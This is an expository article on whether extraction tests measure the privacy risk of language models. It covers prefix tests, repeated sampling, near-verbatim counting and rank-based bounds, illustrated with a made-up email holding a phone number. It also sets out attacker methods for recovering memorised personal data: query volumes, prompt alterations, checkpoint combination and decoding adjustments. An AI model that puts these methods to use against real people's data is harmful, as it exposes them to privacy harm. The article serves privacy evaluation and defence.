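# Whether extraction tests that are not real attacks measure the privacy risk of language models

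## What an extraction test is and how it differs from an attack

Language models sometimes reproduce text from their training data word for word. When that text contains personal information, a model can disclose it to people the text's author never had in mind. *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* (Carlini, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that trains a model on patient data and then releases the model. Researchers and developers measure this risk with extraction tests, in which an evaluator who knows the training text checks whether the model will reproduce it. In an extraction attack, an attacker who does not have the text tries to get it from the model.

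Suppose a company trains a model on a huge collection of text that includes an email from a man named Colin: "Ruth, the clinic has moved me to Thursday. If the lift fails again, wait in the lobby and I'll come down. My new number is 555-0142." An evaluator who has a copy of the training data gives the model the email up to and including "My new number is". If the model continues with 555-0142, the evaluator records a success.

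Now suppose a former partner wants Colin's number. This person has never seen the email and knows nothing about the clinic or the lift. If the model printed 555-0142, the former partner would have no easy way to know it was Colin's. The evaluator has learned something about the model, but not whether the former partner could get the number.

### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In greedy decoding, the program picks the most probable token at each step, so the same prompt always yields the same output. In sampling, it draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, often from a shortlist of the most likely ones, so the output varies between attempts.

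The chance that a model produces a particular text from a particular prompt in one attempt is the text's generation probability. It is the product of the probabilities of the tokens, each computed with all the earlier ones in place. For a text y after a prompt p:

q(y | p) = q(y₁ | p) × q(y₂ | p, y₁) × q(y₃ | p, y₁, y₂) × …

Suppose that Colin's number takes seven tokens, one per digit, and that the model gives each correct digit a probability of 0.9. The generation probability is then 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, so the number appears in about half of samples. If one correct digit instead has a probability of 0.4 and a wrong digit in that position has 0.5, sampling still yields the full number about one time in five, but greedy decoding never does, because it picks the wrong digit. An evaluator can therefore report opposite results for the same model and the same email depending on the decoding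 rule.

It also matters which model the evaluator tests, because text extracted from a base model may never reach users of the finished product. Developers first train a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Most people use a chat model, which is a base model trained further to hold a conversation and to decline some requests. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways in which this further training obstructs extraction. A chat model starts writing only after a marker that opens its own turn, so a user cannot make it carry on from the middle of someone else's sentence. It may also decline to continue. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the opening of a memorised passage about the BBC, it replied with an apology instead of the rest. Companies may also filter prompts and outputs, so *The Files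 are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) distinguishes the model from the larger system around it.

### Memorisation, extraction and regurgitation

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes two concepts that people often confuse: memorisation, which is a fact about the model, and extraction, which is a fact about its outputs. A training text counts as memorised when the model gives it a probability too high for the text's predictability to explain. For example, any model trained on enough American English will give a fair probability to "555" after "My new number is", but general patterns in the language don't make "0142" a likely continuation.

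Cooper and Grimmelmann add the term "regurgitation" for any output that copies training text, whatever the user intended, and reserve "extraction" for cases where the user intended to get the copy. If a stranger asks a chatbot for a sample email and Colin's number appears in it, the model has regurgitated the number even though nobody attacked the model.

They also point out that "extraction" has a somewhat different meaning in security research, where it usually refers to an attack by someone without the training data. Some papers still mix the two senses. *CTIGuardian* (2025), a paper on privacy leakage from fine-tuned models, uses the evaluator's procedure, including the true prefix, but presents it as an attack by an outside adversary. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) likewise refers to "prefix–suffix extraction attacks". *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan,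 2026) distinguishes the two senses more carefully. Its auditor planted the secret and so "is measuring rather than attacking".

Two related ideas, membership inference and differential privacy, recur in this literature, and developers often treat both as proxies for leakage. Membership inference is deciding whether a given text was in the training data, without recovering any text. For example, someone who already has Colin's entire email would try to determine only whether the model was trained on it. Differential privacy is a guarantee about the training procedure that limits how much any one record, such as Colin's email, can change the trained model's behaviour. A number called epsilon sets the limit.

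### What the evaluator has and an attacker may lack

The evaluator's most visible advantage over an attacker is having the text that comes before the secret. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) prompted models with up to 450 tokens of true training text and checked whether the next 50 came out exactly. They wanted to measure the worst case, and wrote that a practical attack cannot necessarily do the same. If a string appears only after an exact prompt of 100 tokens, they expect that an adversary will probably fail to extract it. How much this advantage matters depends on how easily an attacker could guess the preceding text. Colin's former partner could easily guess the words "My new number is", but not the clinic and the lift.

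The evaluator also has the answer, so they can tell at once whether an output is right. An attacker who samples the model 200 times may end up with 200 phone numbers to check. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) lists checking outputs as one of two main difficulties for anyone working without the training data, along with finding prompts that work. Having the answer also lets the evaluator skip generation. With the whole email and access to the model's probabilities, they can get the probability of every token in the phone number from one pass through the model. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) relies on this shortcut.

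A tester can even use the correct text to choose the test's settings. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) estimates risk by assuming an adversary who adjusts the sampling shortlist at every position so that it is just large enough to include the correct token. Liu, Evans and Xiong acknowledge that a realistic adversary could not do this without knowing where the correct token ranks. The assumption is reasonable for estimating an upper limit on risk, but it does not describe a real attacker.

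Tests and attacks also differ in their targets. Carlini and colleagues drew about 50,000 sequences at random from the training data, and built another sample to over-represent text with many duplicates. The random sample is used to estimate how much of the training data a model will reproduce. That average is of little use to an attacker who wants one person's number, because the email containing it may be far easier or far harder to extract than most. An attacker who would accept anybody's number is in a better position, and can collect whatever the model emits.

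Outsiders have more access to some models than to others. Anyone can download an open model and compute its token probabilities. Liu and colleagues tabulated what outsiders could see and control through commercial interfaces. OpenAI's interface for GPT-5 offered neither token probabilities nor control over decoding. Anthropic's interface for Claude offered control over decoding but no probabilities, and Google's for Gemini offered both, with probabilities for the top 20 tokens. The adversary in *CTIGuardian* can compute the full distribution over next tokens, which none of these three interfaces provided.

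Evaluators often assume fewer queries than a real attacker would have. The standard test makes one greedy attempt per text. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2024) notes that in September 2024 a $5 subscription allowed 500 queries a minute to GPT-4 and 3,500 to GPT-3.5, enough for millions of generations in a day. An attacker can also reword the prompt, or try several sizes and versions of a model that share training data. More, Ganesh and Farnadi extracted up to twice as much by combining such attempts. The extraction test is therefore easier than an attack in some ways and harder in others: the evaluator knows the prefix and the answer, which raises the estimate of risk, but stops after one attempt, which lowers it.

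### The two standard definitions

Nasr and colleagues give two definitions that many later papers repeat. Here, X is the training data and Gen is the model together with its decoding rule.

- **Discoverable memorisation.** Take a training text in X and split it into a prefix p and a target suffix x. The suffix is discoverably memorised if Gen(p) = x. The prompt is the true prefix.
- **Extractable memorisation.** A text x in X is extractably memorised if an adversary without access to X can construct some prompt p such that Gen(p) = x. The prompt may be anything, so long as nobody needs the training data to write it.

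A check for discoverable memorisation is a prefix test. According to *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a paper on software for privacy audits, it is the most widely used way to measure memorisation in industry and academia. The target suffix is normally 50 tokens long, or roughly 37 English words by Cooper's estimate. Researchers chose that length to make a coincidental match very unlikely. Colin's number is much shorter, so a standard prefix test that covered it would be testing a longer passage containing the number.

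The definition of extractable memorisation restricts only the prompt. It does not require the adversary to know that the output is training text, even though it sounds like a description of an attack. Anyone could prompt open models with five-token snippets of Wikipedia, as Nasr and colleagues did, but they then searched the models' training data for matches, which an outsider often cannot do. Even the restriction on prompts is looser in practice, since many published attacks assume access to part of the training data, as *Retracing the Past* (2025) points out.

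Researchers usually call the result of a prefix test an upper bound on leakage, because the evaluator knows everything an attacker might know and more, so the evaluator's count should include whatever an attacker could extract. They call the result of an attack a lower bound, because it includes only what somebody managed to elicit and confirm, and a better attack might find more. Nasr and colleagues put prefix-test results at roughly 1% of the training data for many models, compared with about 0.00001% that a 2021 attack on GPT-2 had verifiably recovered. This gap could mean that true prefixes are far better prompts than anything an attacker can invent. It could also mean that attacks were already eliciting plenty of training text that nobody was able to confirm.

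The prefix test gives an upper bound only if no other prompt or decoding rule would find text that the true prefix misses, and that already looks doubtful. When Nasr and colleagues compared the two methods on one open model, 1,799 sequences turned up in both, and another 618 turned up only in the attack. The attack's count is also an imperfect lower bound. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) observe in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that a "repeat after me" prompt followed by the text itself satisfies the definition of extractable memorisation, even though the model is only copying. If researchers use the training data to confirm the hits, the count may also include text that a real attacker would have overlooked. It is then a lower bound on what the model can emit, but not necessarily on what an attacker could knowingly obtain.

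### Four claims that need separate evidence

Whether an extraction test measures privacy risk depends on which of four claims someone wants to draw from it.

1. **The model encodes the text.** The evidence here is a comparison. The model should give Colin's number a clearly higher probability than it gives to the numbers in similar emails that were not in its training data. Failure to extract the number settles little, since, as *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes, other prompts might have revealed what the chosen ones missed.

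2. **A given prompt produces the text.** An evaluator can show this by running the prompt, or by computing the generation probability and stating how many attempts it implies. It does not follow from the claim about encoding. Cooper and colleagues found passages of books that a model had memorised by their comparison but would not emit in any feasible number of attempts. The "repeat after me" prompt shows that the inference fails in the other direction as well.

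3. **Someone without the text could obtain it and recognise it.** This takes an attempt in which neither the prompts nor the checking draws on the training data. Recognition is easiest for long passages. The researchers behind *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) did not know what the models had trained on, so in claiming extraction they were also claiming that the books had been in the training data. They could defend this because the matches were so long and so close that memorisation was by far the likeliest explanation. Seven digits cannot support an argument of that kind, and Colin's former partner has no original to compare them with.

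4. **A person comes to harm.** Here the evidence concerns Colin more than the model. It matters whether the number still works, whether the output connects it to him, and who else already has it. If Colin's employer lists the number on its website, the model has told his former partner nothing new. If he changed it to get away from that person, a single correct output could be enough to hurt him.

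## Prompting the model with the true preceding text

Cooper and colleagues note that developers often include prefix-test results in the reports they publish with new models. These results depend heavily on choices such as how much preceding text the evaluator supplies and how many tokens have to match.

### How the test works

The evaluator goes through five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of sequences from the training data. Testing all of them would cost too much. For a model with 6 billion parameters and 800 GB of training text, Carlini and colleagues estimated that it would keep one graphics processor busy for over 30 years.
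2. Split each sequence into a prefix, normally of 50 tokens, and a target suffix made up of the next 50.
3. Give the model the prefix and let it generate 50 tokens by greedy decoding.
4. Compare the output with the target suffix. Only an exact match counts.
5. Report the share of sequences that matched.

For example, Cooper and colleagues tested the open model OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. The model reproduced the suffixes of 37 passages (0.74%).

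The evaluator needs to know what the model was trained on. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) points out that outsiders increasingly don't know this, for instance with Llama and ChatGPT. They have to rely on the developer's own figures or study models whose training data is public.

The test requires an exact match, so a single wrong punctuation mark counts as a failure. *How much more extraction risk do we find* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B continued a passage correctly except for the last punctuation mark, where it put an ellipsis instead of a full stop. Yet it gave the true text a probability of 0.143, barely less than the 0.148 it gave its own version, so repeated sampling would soon have produced the original.

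Requiring an exact match can hide a real disclosure of private information. Suppose the target suffix ends with Colin's phone number. If the model writes "I will come down" where Colin wrote "I'll come down", and then gives the right number, the test still records a failure. More and colleagues counted twice as many extractions of 500-token suffixes when they accepted outputs that were at least 95% the same as the original.

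### Why 50 tokens

The 50-token threshold comes from work on cleaning training data. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) wanted to remove passages that appeared in more than one document. They reasoned that two people rarely express an idea in identical words unless one copied the other or both quoted the same source. After a statistical analysis, they set 50 tokens as the shortest match to remove.

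Carlini and colleagues then used the same length, 50 tokens, to measure memorisation. Nasr and colleagues later justified it by looking for chance overlaps in news articles newer than the largest training sets. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

When Cooper and colleagues shortened the Wikipedia suffixes to 10 tokens, the share reproduced rose to 7.54%, but some of the increase came from phrases that a good model could predict without having seen the passage. This makes it hard to choose a suffix length when testing for something like a seven-digit number, because a short suffix can count lucky guesses as successes, while a long one requires the model to reproduce surrounding words that no attacker needs.

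Researchers agree less about prefix length. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier tests with prefixes of 20 to 1,998 tokens.

### Model size, repetition and prompt length

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used the prefix test to find out what makes a model reproduce more of its training data. They worked mainly with GPT-Neo, a family of four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. All four were trained on the Pile, a public 825 GB collection of text.

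Most of their results come from the sample weighted towards duplicated text, which contained about 500,000 sequences. In this sample:

- A model with ten times as many parameters reproduced 19 percentage points more of the sequences.
- The share reproduced rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies in the training data. Models rarely reproduced strings with only a few copies.
- The largest model reproduced 33% of sequences after a 50-token prefix and 65% after a 450-token prefix.

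To test whether larger models were just better at guessing, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on a different dataset. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them correctly, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

The 33% and 65% figures are a poor estimate of how much of the Pile the model would reproduce, because most of the Pile is not heavily duplicated. To estimate that, Carlini and colleagues used a uniform random sample. With 950 tokens of preceding text, the largest model reproduced only 7% of suffixes and the smallest 4%. The largest GPT-2 model, which had never trained on the Pile, reproduced 2%. They concluded that at least 1% of the Pile was extractable from the largest model and not from GPT-2.

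Later work has largely confirmed the effect of size. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), models with 1 billion parameters memorised less than otherwise identical models with 3 billion. The relationship is regular enough that *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) uses it to estimate the size of models whose developers keep their size secret. But the relationship holds best within a family of models. Carlini and colleagues found that the 66-billion-parameter OPT model, whose developers had removed duplicates from its training data, memorised a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model.

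The effect of repetition has held up too. Xu and colleagues trained models from scratch and controlled how often each book excerpt appeared in the training data. Given 50 tokens, their 8-billion-parameter model could reproduce the next 8,000 exactly for 248 of the excerpts that appeared 128 times. When an excerpt appeared fewer than eight times, none of their models could reproduce even the next 50 tokens. According to the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), it remains uncertain whether duplication has the same effect on different kinds of text, such as code and prose.

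The number of copies matters for personal information, much of which appears only once or twice in the training data. If Colin's email appears once, the extraction rates for heavily duplicated text don't apply to it. But if Ruth and others quoted it in a long chain of replies, the data may contain a dozen copies.

The finding about prompt length needs the most revision, because Xu and colleagues found that the effect of length depends on where in the excerpt the prefix starts. Each of their excerpts filled the model's context window, the stretch of text a model can process at once. When the prefix started at the very beginning of an excerpt, short prefixes worked best, and longer ones made the smaller models recall less. When it started even slightly further in, recall dropped sharply. Longer prefixes then helped but never made up the whole loss. Xu and colleagues think models rely on the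 first tokens in the window as a cue for retrieving the rest.

The results of More and colleagues fit this pattern. They took their prefixes from the middle of 2,049-token sequences, and longer prefixes worked better on average. Testing only the openings of documents may therefore give a different extraction rate from testing passages throughout, and personal details can appear anywhere in a document.

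### Whether the result is an upper bound

Carlini and colleagues presented their prefix-test results as a lower bound on how much of the Pile was extractable, though researchers usually call such results an upper bound. Their results give one reason to doubt the upper bound. Among sequences with 100 copies in the training data, the model's output matched the true suffix 15.8% of the time, but the prefix and output together appeared somewhere in the training data 32.6% of the time. The rates differ because the same prefix can have different continuations in different documents, and the test accepts only one of them. Suppose a hospital begins all its discharge letters with the same 50 tokens. If an evaluator tests one patient's letter and the model continues with another patient's details, the test records a failure.

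More and colleagues looked at what happens when an attacker can try several prompts and several models. They take a set of models Gen₁, …, Genₖ with shared training data, and a set of ways F₁, …, Fᵣ to alter a prompt, such as shortening it, deleting random tokens or adding random characters at the front. A suffix x that follows a prefix p is "composite discoverably memorised" if

Genᵢ(Fⱼ(p)) = x for at least one model i and one alteration j.

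A single success is enough, so adding more models or prompts can only raise the rate. More and colleagues measured the increase on 100,000 sequences from the training data of Pythia, a family of open models released with checkpoints, or copies saved at different points during training. Combining several prompt lengths extracted more than the longest prompt alone. Combining checkpoints raised extraction by more than half. When the researchers varied two things at once, such as prompt length and model size, they extracted two to three times as much as with their default of one model and a 50-token prefix. Combining prompt lengths and checkpoints also raised extraction from an OLMo model with 7 billion parameters.

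A short prompt can extract a text that a longer prompt containing it cannot, because greedy decoding succeeds only if the correct token is the most probable one at every position. Suppose that after "My new number is", each correct digit of Colin's number is slightly more probable than the alternatives. A longer prompt also mentions the clinic, and the training data may include many clinic numbers that start differently. If that makes a wrong digit the most probable at even one position, the match fails, even if the extra text made every other correct digit more probable. Longer prompts can therefore succeed more often overall and still fail on some texts that shorter prompts extract.

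Part of the gain may also come from the test's yes-or-no scoring. When two tokens are almost equally likely, as in the *Gatsby* example, a trivial change to the prompt can turn a failure into a success. Sampling repeatedly from the true prefix might have found many of the same texts.

It is also unclear how many real attackers could get the full gain. Checkpoints contributed the most to it, and companies rarely release those of their commercial models. More and colleagues argue that successive versions of ChatGPT or Llama offer similar access, but those versions may have different training data, whereas Pythia's checkpoints all come from the same training run. The researchers also made every altered prompt by changing the true prefix.

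Liu, Evans and Xiong found that searching for a better prompt helped much less. They trained GPT-2 further on the Enron emails, a public collection of messages from a bankrupt energy company, and compared different prompts for 200 suffixes of 50 tokens. For each kind of prompt, they averaged the logarithm of the generation probability. One method started from 100 tokens of true prefix and revised them over 72 rounds to bring the output closer to the target. It used hundreds of times more queries, but the resulting prompts barely beat the original 50-token prefix. Supplying all the preceding text worked best, but it was usually only slightly better than supplying the last 100 tokens.

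These results are compatible with those of More and colleagues. Liu and colleagues compared prompts by their average performance, while More and colleagues counted every text that at least one prompt extracted. The true prefix can perform almost as well as the best single prompt and still miss texts that other prompts would extract. Liu and colleagues also tested only one small model and one optimisation method, so a better method might extract more. An evaluator who can run only one prompt per text has good reason to use the true prefix, but the result is not a strict upper bound.

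### Models that fill in blanks

The prefix test was designed for autoregressive models, which write from left to right, one token at a time. A diffusion language model instead starts with a text in which some or all of the tokens are blank, and fills in the blanks over several steps, in no fixed order, using the text on both sides. There is no particular reason to put the hidden text at the end when testing such a model.

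*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test by letting the evaluator hide any set of tokens in a training text. The model succeeds if it restores every hidden token exactly. A text counts as extractable if the chance of at least one success in n attempts is p or higher. The usual prefix test is the special case in which all the hidden tokens come at the end.

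The evaluator must also decide how many steps the model gets. If the model fills in all seven digits of Colin's number in one step, it predicts each digit without access to the others, whereas filling in one digit per step lets it use those already in place. Luo and colleagues prove that using more steps makes exact recovery more likely, provided that extra correct text never reduces the chance of recovering the rest. The results on Pythia suggest that this assumption fails for some individual texts, at least in autoregressive models. Still, recovery improved on average with more steps in Luo and colleagues' experiments.

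They trained an autoregressive model and a diffusion model of the same size on the same data, then trained both further on the Enron emails. They gave the same further training to LLaDA-8B, a larger diffusion model that had already been trained on far more text. Each model was then prompted with the 100 tokens before an email address or phone number. The table shows how many of these addresses and numbers each model had at least a 50% chance of producing within 10,000 attempts.

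| Model | Steps | Email addresses (of 3,000) | Phone numbers (of 3,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, 1.1 billion parameters | One per token | 213 | 5 |
| Diffusion, 1.1 billion parameters | One in total | 0 | 0 |
| Diffusion, 1.1 billion parameters | One per token | 16 | 0 |
| LLaDA-8B | One in total | 9 | 7 |
| LLaDA-8B | One per token | 179 | 23 |

An evaluator could thus report either 9 or 179 extractable email addresses for LLaDA-8B, depending only on the number of steps. The comparison between the two smaller models also favours diffusion in one respect, because both received only the text before the secret. Luo and colleagues note that an autoregressive model learns to continue a text. A diffusion model can also use the text after the secret. Their result suggests that the diffusion model leaks less to someone who has the preceding text, but it doesn't show how much the model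 would leak to someone with a court document in which only a name is blacked out.

The training method can also change which texts the prefix test finds. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* compares ordinary left-to-right training with training that includes filling in missing middle sections. Given true prefixes, each type of model reproduced some passages that the other did not.

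### What the true prefix does to the estimate

The prefix test overstates the risk that someone without the preceding text could extract a particular secret. The 2022 results on prompt length give some idea of how much. A test with 50 tokens of preceding text would miss about half of the sequences that the largest GPT-Neo model reproduced after 450. Colin's former partner, who can guess only "My new number is", has far fewer than 50 tokens.

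Some people have the prefix or can reconstruct it. A former hospital employee might know the standard wording of the hospital's discharge letters, and a journalist might have a redacted copy of a document. A single greedy attempt may understate the risk from such people, because they can reword the prompt or try another version of the model. When More and colleagues prompted Pythia with the text before 2,000 pieces of personal information, the best single model produced 22% of them. Combining model sizes raised this to 31%, and combining checkpoints raised it to 33%. These figures still depend on an evaluator who can recognise the right answer.

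An evaluator can make the test more realistic by giving the model only what a particular kind of attacker would plausibly know. For the former hospital employee, that might be the standard opening of a discharge letter with a patient's name filled in.

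## How many queries an extraction would take

The standard prefix test makes one greedy attempt per text, but most attackers can sample the model many times. Researchers have therefore begun to estimate how many attempts it would take to extract a given text.

### What one greedy attempt hides

In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2025) prompted Pythia 12B, the largest model in the Pythia family, with the first 50 tokens of a training passage. The model ranked the correct token first at 49 of the next 50 positions and second at the 37th. Greedy decoding therefore picked a wrong token at the 37th position and diverged from the original. A test that uses greedy decoding counts this as a failure, but sampling produces the whole suffix 16.2% of the time, or about once in six attempts.

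A greedy test can also make extraction look easier than it is. Suppose the correct token is the most probable one at all 50 positions, with a probability of 0.883 each time. Greedy decoding then reproduces the suffix on every run, but someone using a chatbot that samples its output would get that suffix with probability 0.883⁵⁰, or about 0.002. *How much more extraction risk do we find* compares a text like this with one whose generation probability is 0.5. The first takes about 500 samples to appear on average and the second takes two, yet a greedy test may count both as extracted.

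### From a probability to a number of attempts

The number of attempts follows from the generation probability, q. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − q. If the attempts are independent, n of them all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Hayes and colleagues call a text "(n, p)-discoverably extractable" if this chance is at least p. (Here p is the chance of success that the evaluator asks for, not the prefix.) Rearranging gives the number of attempts needed:

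n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

A 95% chance of success takes 5 attempts for a text with q = 0.5 and about 1,500 for a text with q = 0.002. Colin's phone number, with a probability of 0.9 for each of its seven digits, also takes 5. In the earlier variant, where one wrong digit is more probable than the right one and greedy decoding always fails, 13 samples are enough.

The evaluator can calculate the probability of the suffix without generating any text, because one pass through the whole text gives the probability of every suffix token. If sampling is limited to the 40 most probable tokens at each step, the evaluator sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest before multiplying the probabilities of the suffix tokens. The same pass also gives results for other ways of dividing the text into prefix and suffix.

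To check the shortcut, Hayes and colleagues had Pythia 6.9B generate 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages. The share of successes matched the value given by the formula.

### What repeated sampling finds

Hayes and colleagues mainly tested Pythia models on 10,000 texts from the Enron emails, which are part of the Pile. They used 50-token prefixes and suffixes, and sampled from a shortlist of 40 tokens. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the suffixes from Pythia 2.8B. With unlimited attempts, the figure rose to 9.04%. For Pythia 12B, it rose from 3.07% to 16.07%.

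Hayes and colleagues describe these maximum rates as the worst case, but the rates depend on the shortlist. For about nine in ten of the suffixes, at least one correct token was not among Pythia 2.8B's 40 most probable, so the suffix had no chance of appearing. Without a shortlist, every text has some chance of appearing, though producing it may take more attempts than anyone could make.

The greedy extraction rate can be too high or too low, depending on how many queries the attacker can make and what chance of success is required. For Pythia 2.8B, if a text counts as extracted when the attacker has a 10% chance of getting it, sampling overtakes the greedy rate within a few attempts. Requiring a 50% chance raises that to more than 17 attempts, and requiring 99.9% raises it to more than 169. A strict limit on queries could therefore keep the risk to a particular text below what a greedy test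 suggests.

Allowing for repeated sampling can change which model looks safer. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy extraction rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size trained on the same data. But when Hayes and colleagues allowed for repeated sampling, GPT-Neo had the higher extraction rate at every number of attempts they compared.

Given enough attempts, a model might produce some texts by luck. To measure how often this happens, Hayes and colleagues ran the same test on 10,000 emails from a spam-filtering dataset that they treated as unseen. For 0.3% of these emails, Pythia 2.8B had at least a 90% chance of producing the text within 500,000 attempts, compared with 4.4% of the Enron texts. Some of this difference may not be due to memorisation, because spam and office email are different kinds of writing.

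Hayes and colleagues don't recommend particular values of n and p. They argue that a developer might accept a higher risk for stock phrases than for personal information, and suggest basing n on how many queries an attacker could make. An attacker could make 1,500 in three minutes at the rate of 500 queries a minute that More and colleagues reported for GPT-4 in 2024.

### Counting near misses

So far, an attempt has counted as a success only if every token is right. For the *Gatsby* passage described earlier, Llama 1 13B was about as likely to produce the exact text as a version with a different final punctuation mark. A third version, with two small differences, had a probability of 0.067. All three are recognisably the same passage, and together they made up about 36% of samples.

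In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) try to estimate the total probability of all such variants. In their main experiments, they count a continuation if it is within five edits of the target suffix, where each edit adds, removes or replaces one token.

An evaluator cannot add up the probabilities of all the variants one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 1.6 million ways to replace one token in a 50-token suffix, and more than a trillion ways to replace up to two. Sampling avoids the enumeration but takes too long. If the variants have a combined probability of 0.01, an evaluator needs about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them. Measuring a combined probability of 0.001 reliably takes about 100,000 samples per passage.

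Cooper and colleagues instead use a form of beam search, a method that follows several promising continuations at once:

1. Start from the prefix and list the 40 most probable next tokens, with their probabilities.
2. Keep the 20 most probable continuations.
3. Extend each of these by its own 40 most probable next tokens, which gives 800 candidates, and again keep the best 20.
4. Repeat until the continuations are 50 tokens long, but keep all 800 candidates at the last step.
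5. Select the candidates within five edits of the target suffix and add up their probabilities.

The total is a lower bound because each probability in it is exact and the search may miss some variants. The search takes about as much compute as generating 20 samples.

The search works well for memorised text because a long continuation can have a substantial probability only if most of its tokens are the model's first choices. For 50 tokens to have a combined probability of 0.001, they must average about 0.87 each. A token that isn't the first choice has a probability of at most 0.5, and ten such tokens would bring the combined probability below 0.001. The continuation can therefore depart from the first choice at most nine times, and the search is likely to find it. For one passage that Cooper and colleagues also sampled 10,000 times, the search found 89% of the probability that sampling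 had estimated.

For the *Gatsby* passage, the search gives a total probability of at least 0.716, five times that of the exact text. Someone with the prefix would get a recognisable copy in about five out of seven attempts, compared with one in seven for an exact copy.

Cooper and colleagues then compared four ways of counting extracted passages, using 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B. For the probabilistic counts, they required a probability of at least 0.001, a threshold that earlier work had checked for false positives. The table shows the share of passages that each method counted as extracted.

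| Method | Exact match | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy attempt | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Generation probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Allowing small differences raised the greedy rate more than allowing repeated attempts did. Together, the two changes roughly quadrupled it. On passages written after the model's training data ended, all the rates stayed close to zero.

The effect was much larger for *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 2 70B. Allowing five edits added 1,606 passages that did not count under exact matching. For 1,289 of them, the exact text could not have appeared under the sampling settings. The differences were often trivial, such as a space after a dash.

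For personal information, though, a near miss can be worthless. Suppose the model reproduces Colin's email except for two digits of his phone number. The output is within five edits of the original, but the number won't reach Colin. Hayes and colleagues give a similar example from a Wikipedia article about a Japanese handball player. Pythia 12B's greedy continuation of the article's opening puts him at the 1984 Olympics, while the article puts him at the 1988 Olympics. The two versions differ in five of 50 tokens, so a five-edit test would accept the wrong year. A privacy test could avoid this problem by allowing differences in the surrounding words while requiring the secret to be exact.

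### Texts the model partly remembers

Another way to measure near misses is to count how often the correct token is not the model's most likely token. In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* (2026), Chen and Shokri did this for 7,000 texts from seven parts of the Pile, using the last ten tokens of each text as the suffix and everything before them as the prefix. For Pythia 6.9B, the correct token ranked first at all ten positions in 10.5% of the texts, and at eight or nine positions in another 18.7%.

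A modified decoding method recovered about 9% of the suffixes with one miss and 0.2% of those with two, none of which greedy decoding recovers. But it failed on about 13% of the suffixes that greedy decoding gets right, so an attacker who didn't know which kind of text they were after would gain some suffixes and lose others.

Chen and Shokri describe the texts with one or two misses as partly memorised, but they don't report the same counts for texts outside the training data. Many of the texts may be partly memorised, but a good model can often predict eight or nine tokens out of ten in a licence notice or a routine piece of code without having seen it. Code had by far the most suffixes with no misses, at over 40%.

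When the correct token wasn't the first choice, it was still among the 20 most probable tokens in 72% to 82% of cases, depending on the dataset. An attacker who can change the decoding settings may be able to make a lower-ranked token more likely.

### The best case for an attacker

The results above depend on the sampling settings. In Hayes and colleagues' experiments, sampling from a shortlist of two tokens extracted more than sampling from a shortlist of 40 with one attempt, but less with many. Any fixed setting will be wrong for some texts, so Liu and colleagues look for a limit that holds for every setting.

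The (l, b)-inextractability measure borrows from cryptography, which rates a system by the work needed to break it. A model that people can reach only through an interface is "(l, b)-inextractable" if an attacker needs at least 2ᵇ queries on average to obtain any protected passage of l tokens. That minimum is one query if b is 0, about 1,000 if b is 10, and about a million if b is 20. A 95% chance of success takes about three times the average number of queries.

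The score for a whole dataset depends on its most exposed passage. If greedy decoding can reproduce even one passage, b is 0, however safe the others are. So to compare models, Liu and colleagues also report the share of passages an attacker could extract at a given b.

To find b for a passage, they use the rank of each correct token. Suppose the correct token is the model's fourth choice. The attacker can change the length of the shortlist and the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more or less equal, but neither changes the order of the tokens. Any shortlist that includes the fourth choice also includes the three tokens above it, each at least as probable, so the correct token's probability can't exceed 1/4. The attacker can get close to 1/4 by cutting the shortlist off after the fourth token and setting a high temperature, which makes all four almost equally likely.

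In general, a token of rank r has a probability of at most 1/r. For a suffix whose tokens have ranks r₁ to r_l, the generation probability is at most

(1/r₁) × (1/r₂) × … × (1/r_l)

Take the last three digits of Colin's number, 142, and suppose the model ranks them as follows:

| Correct digit | Rank | Probability with ordinary sampling | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
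| 4 | 2 | 0.3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.05 | 1/4 |
| All three | | 0.009 | 1/8 |

The three digits appear together about once in 111 attempts with ordinary sampling. Ideal settings raise this rate to once in 8, so b is 3.

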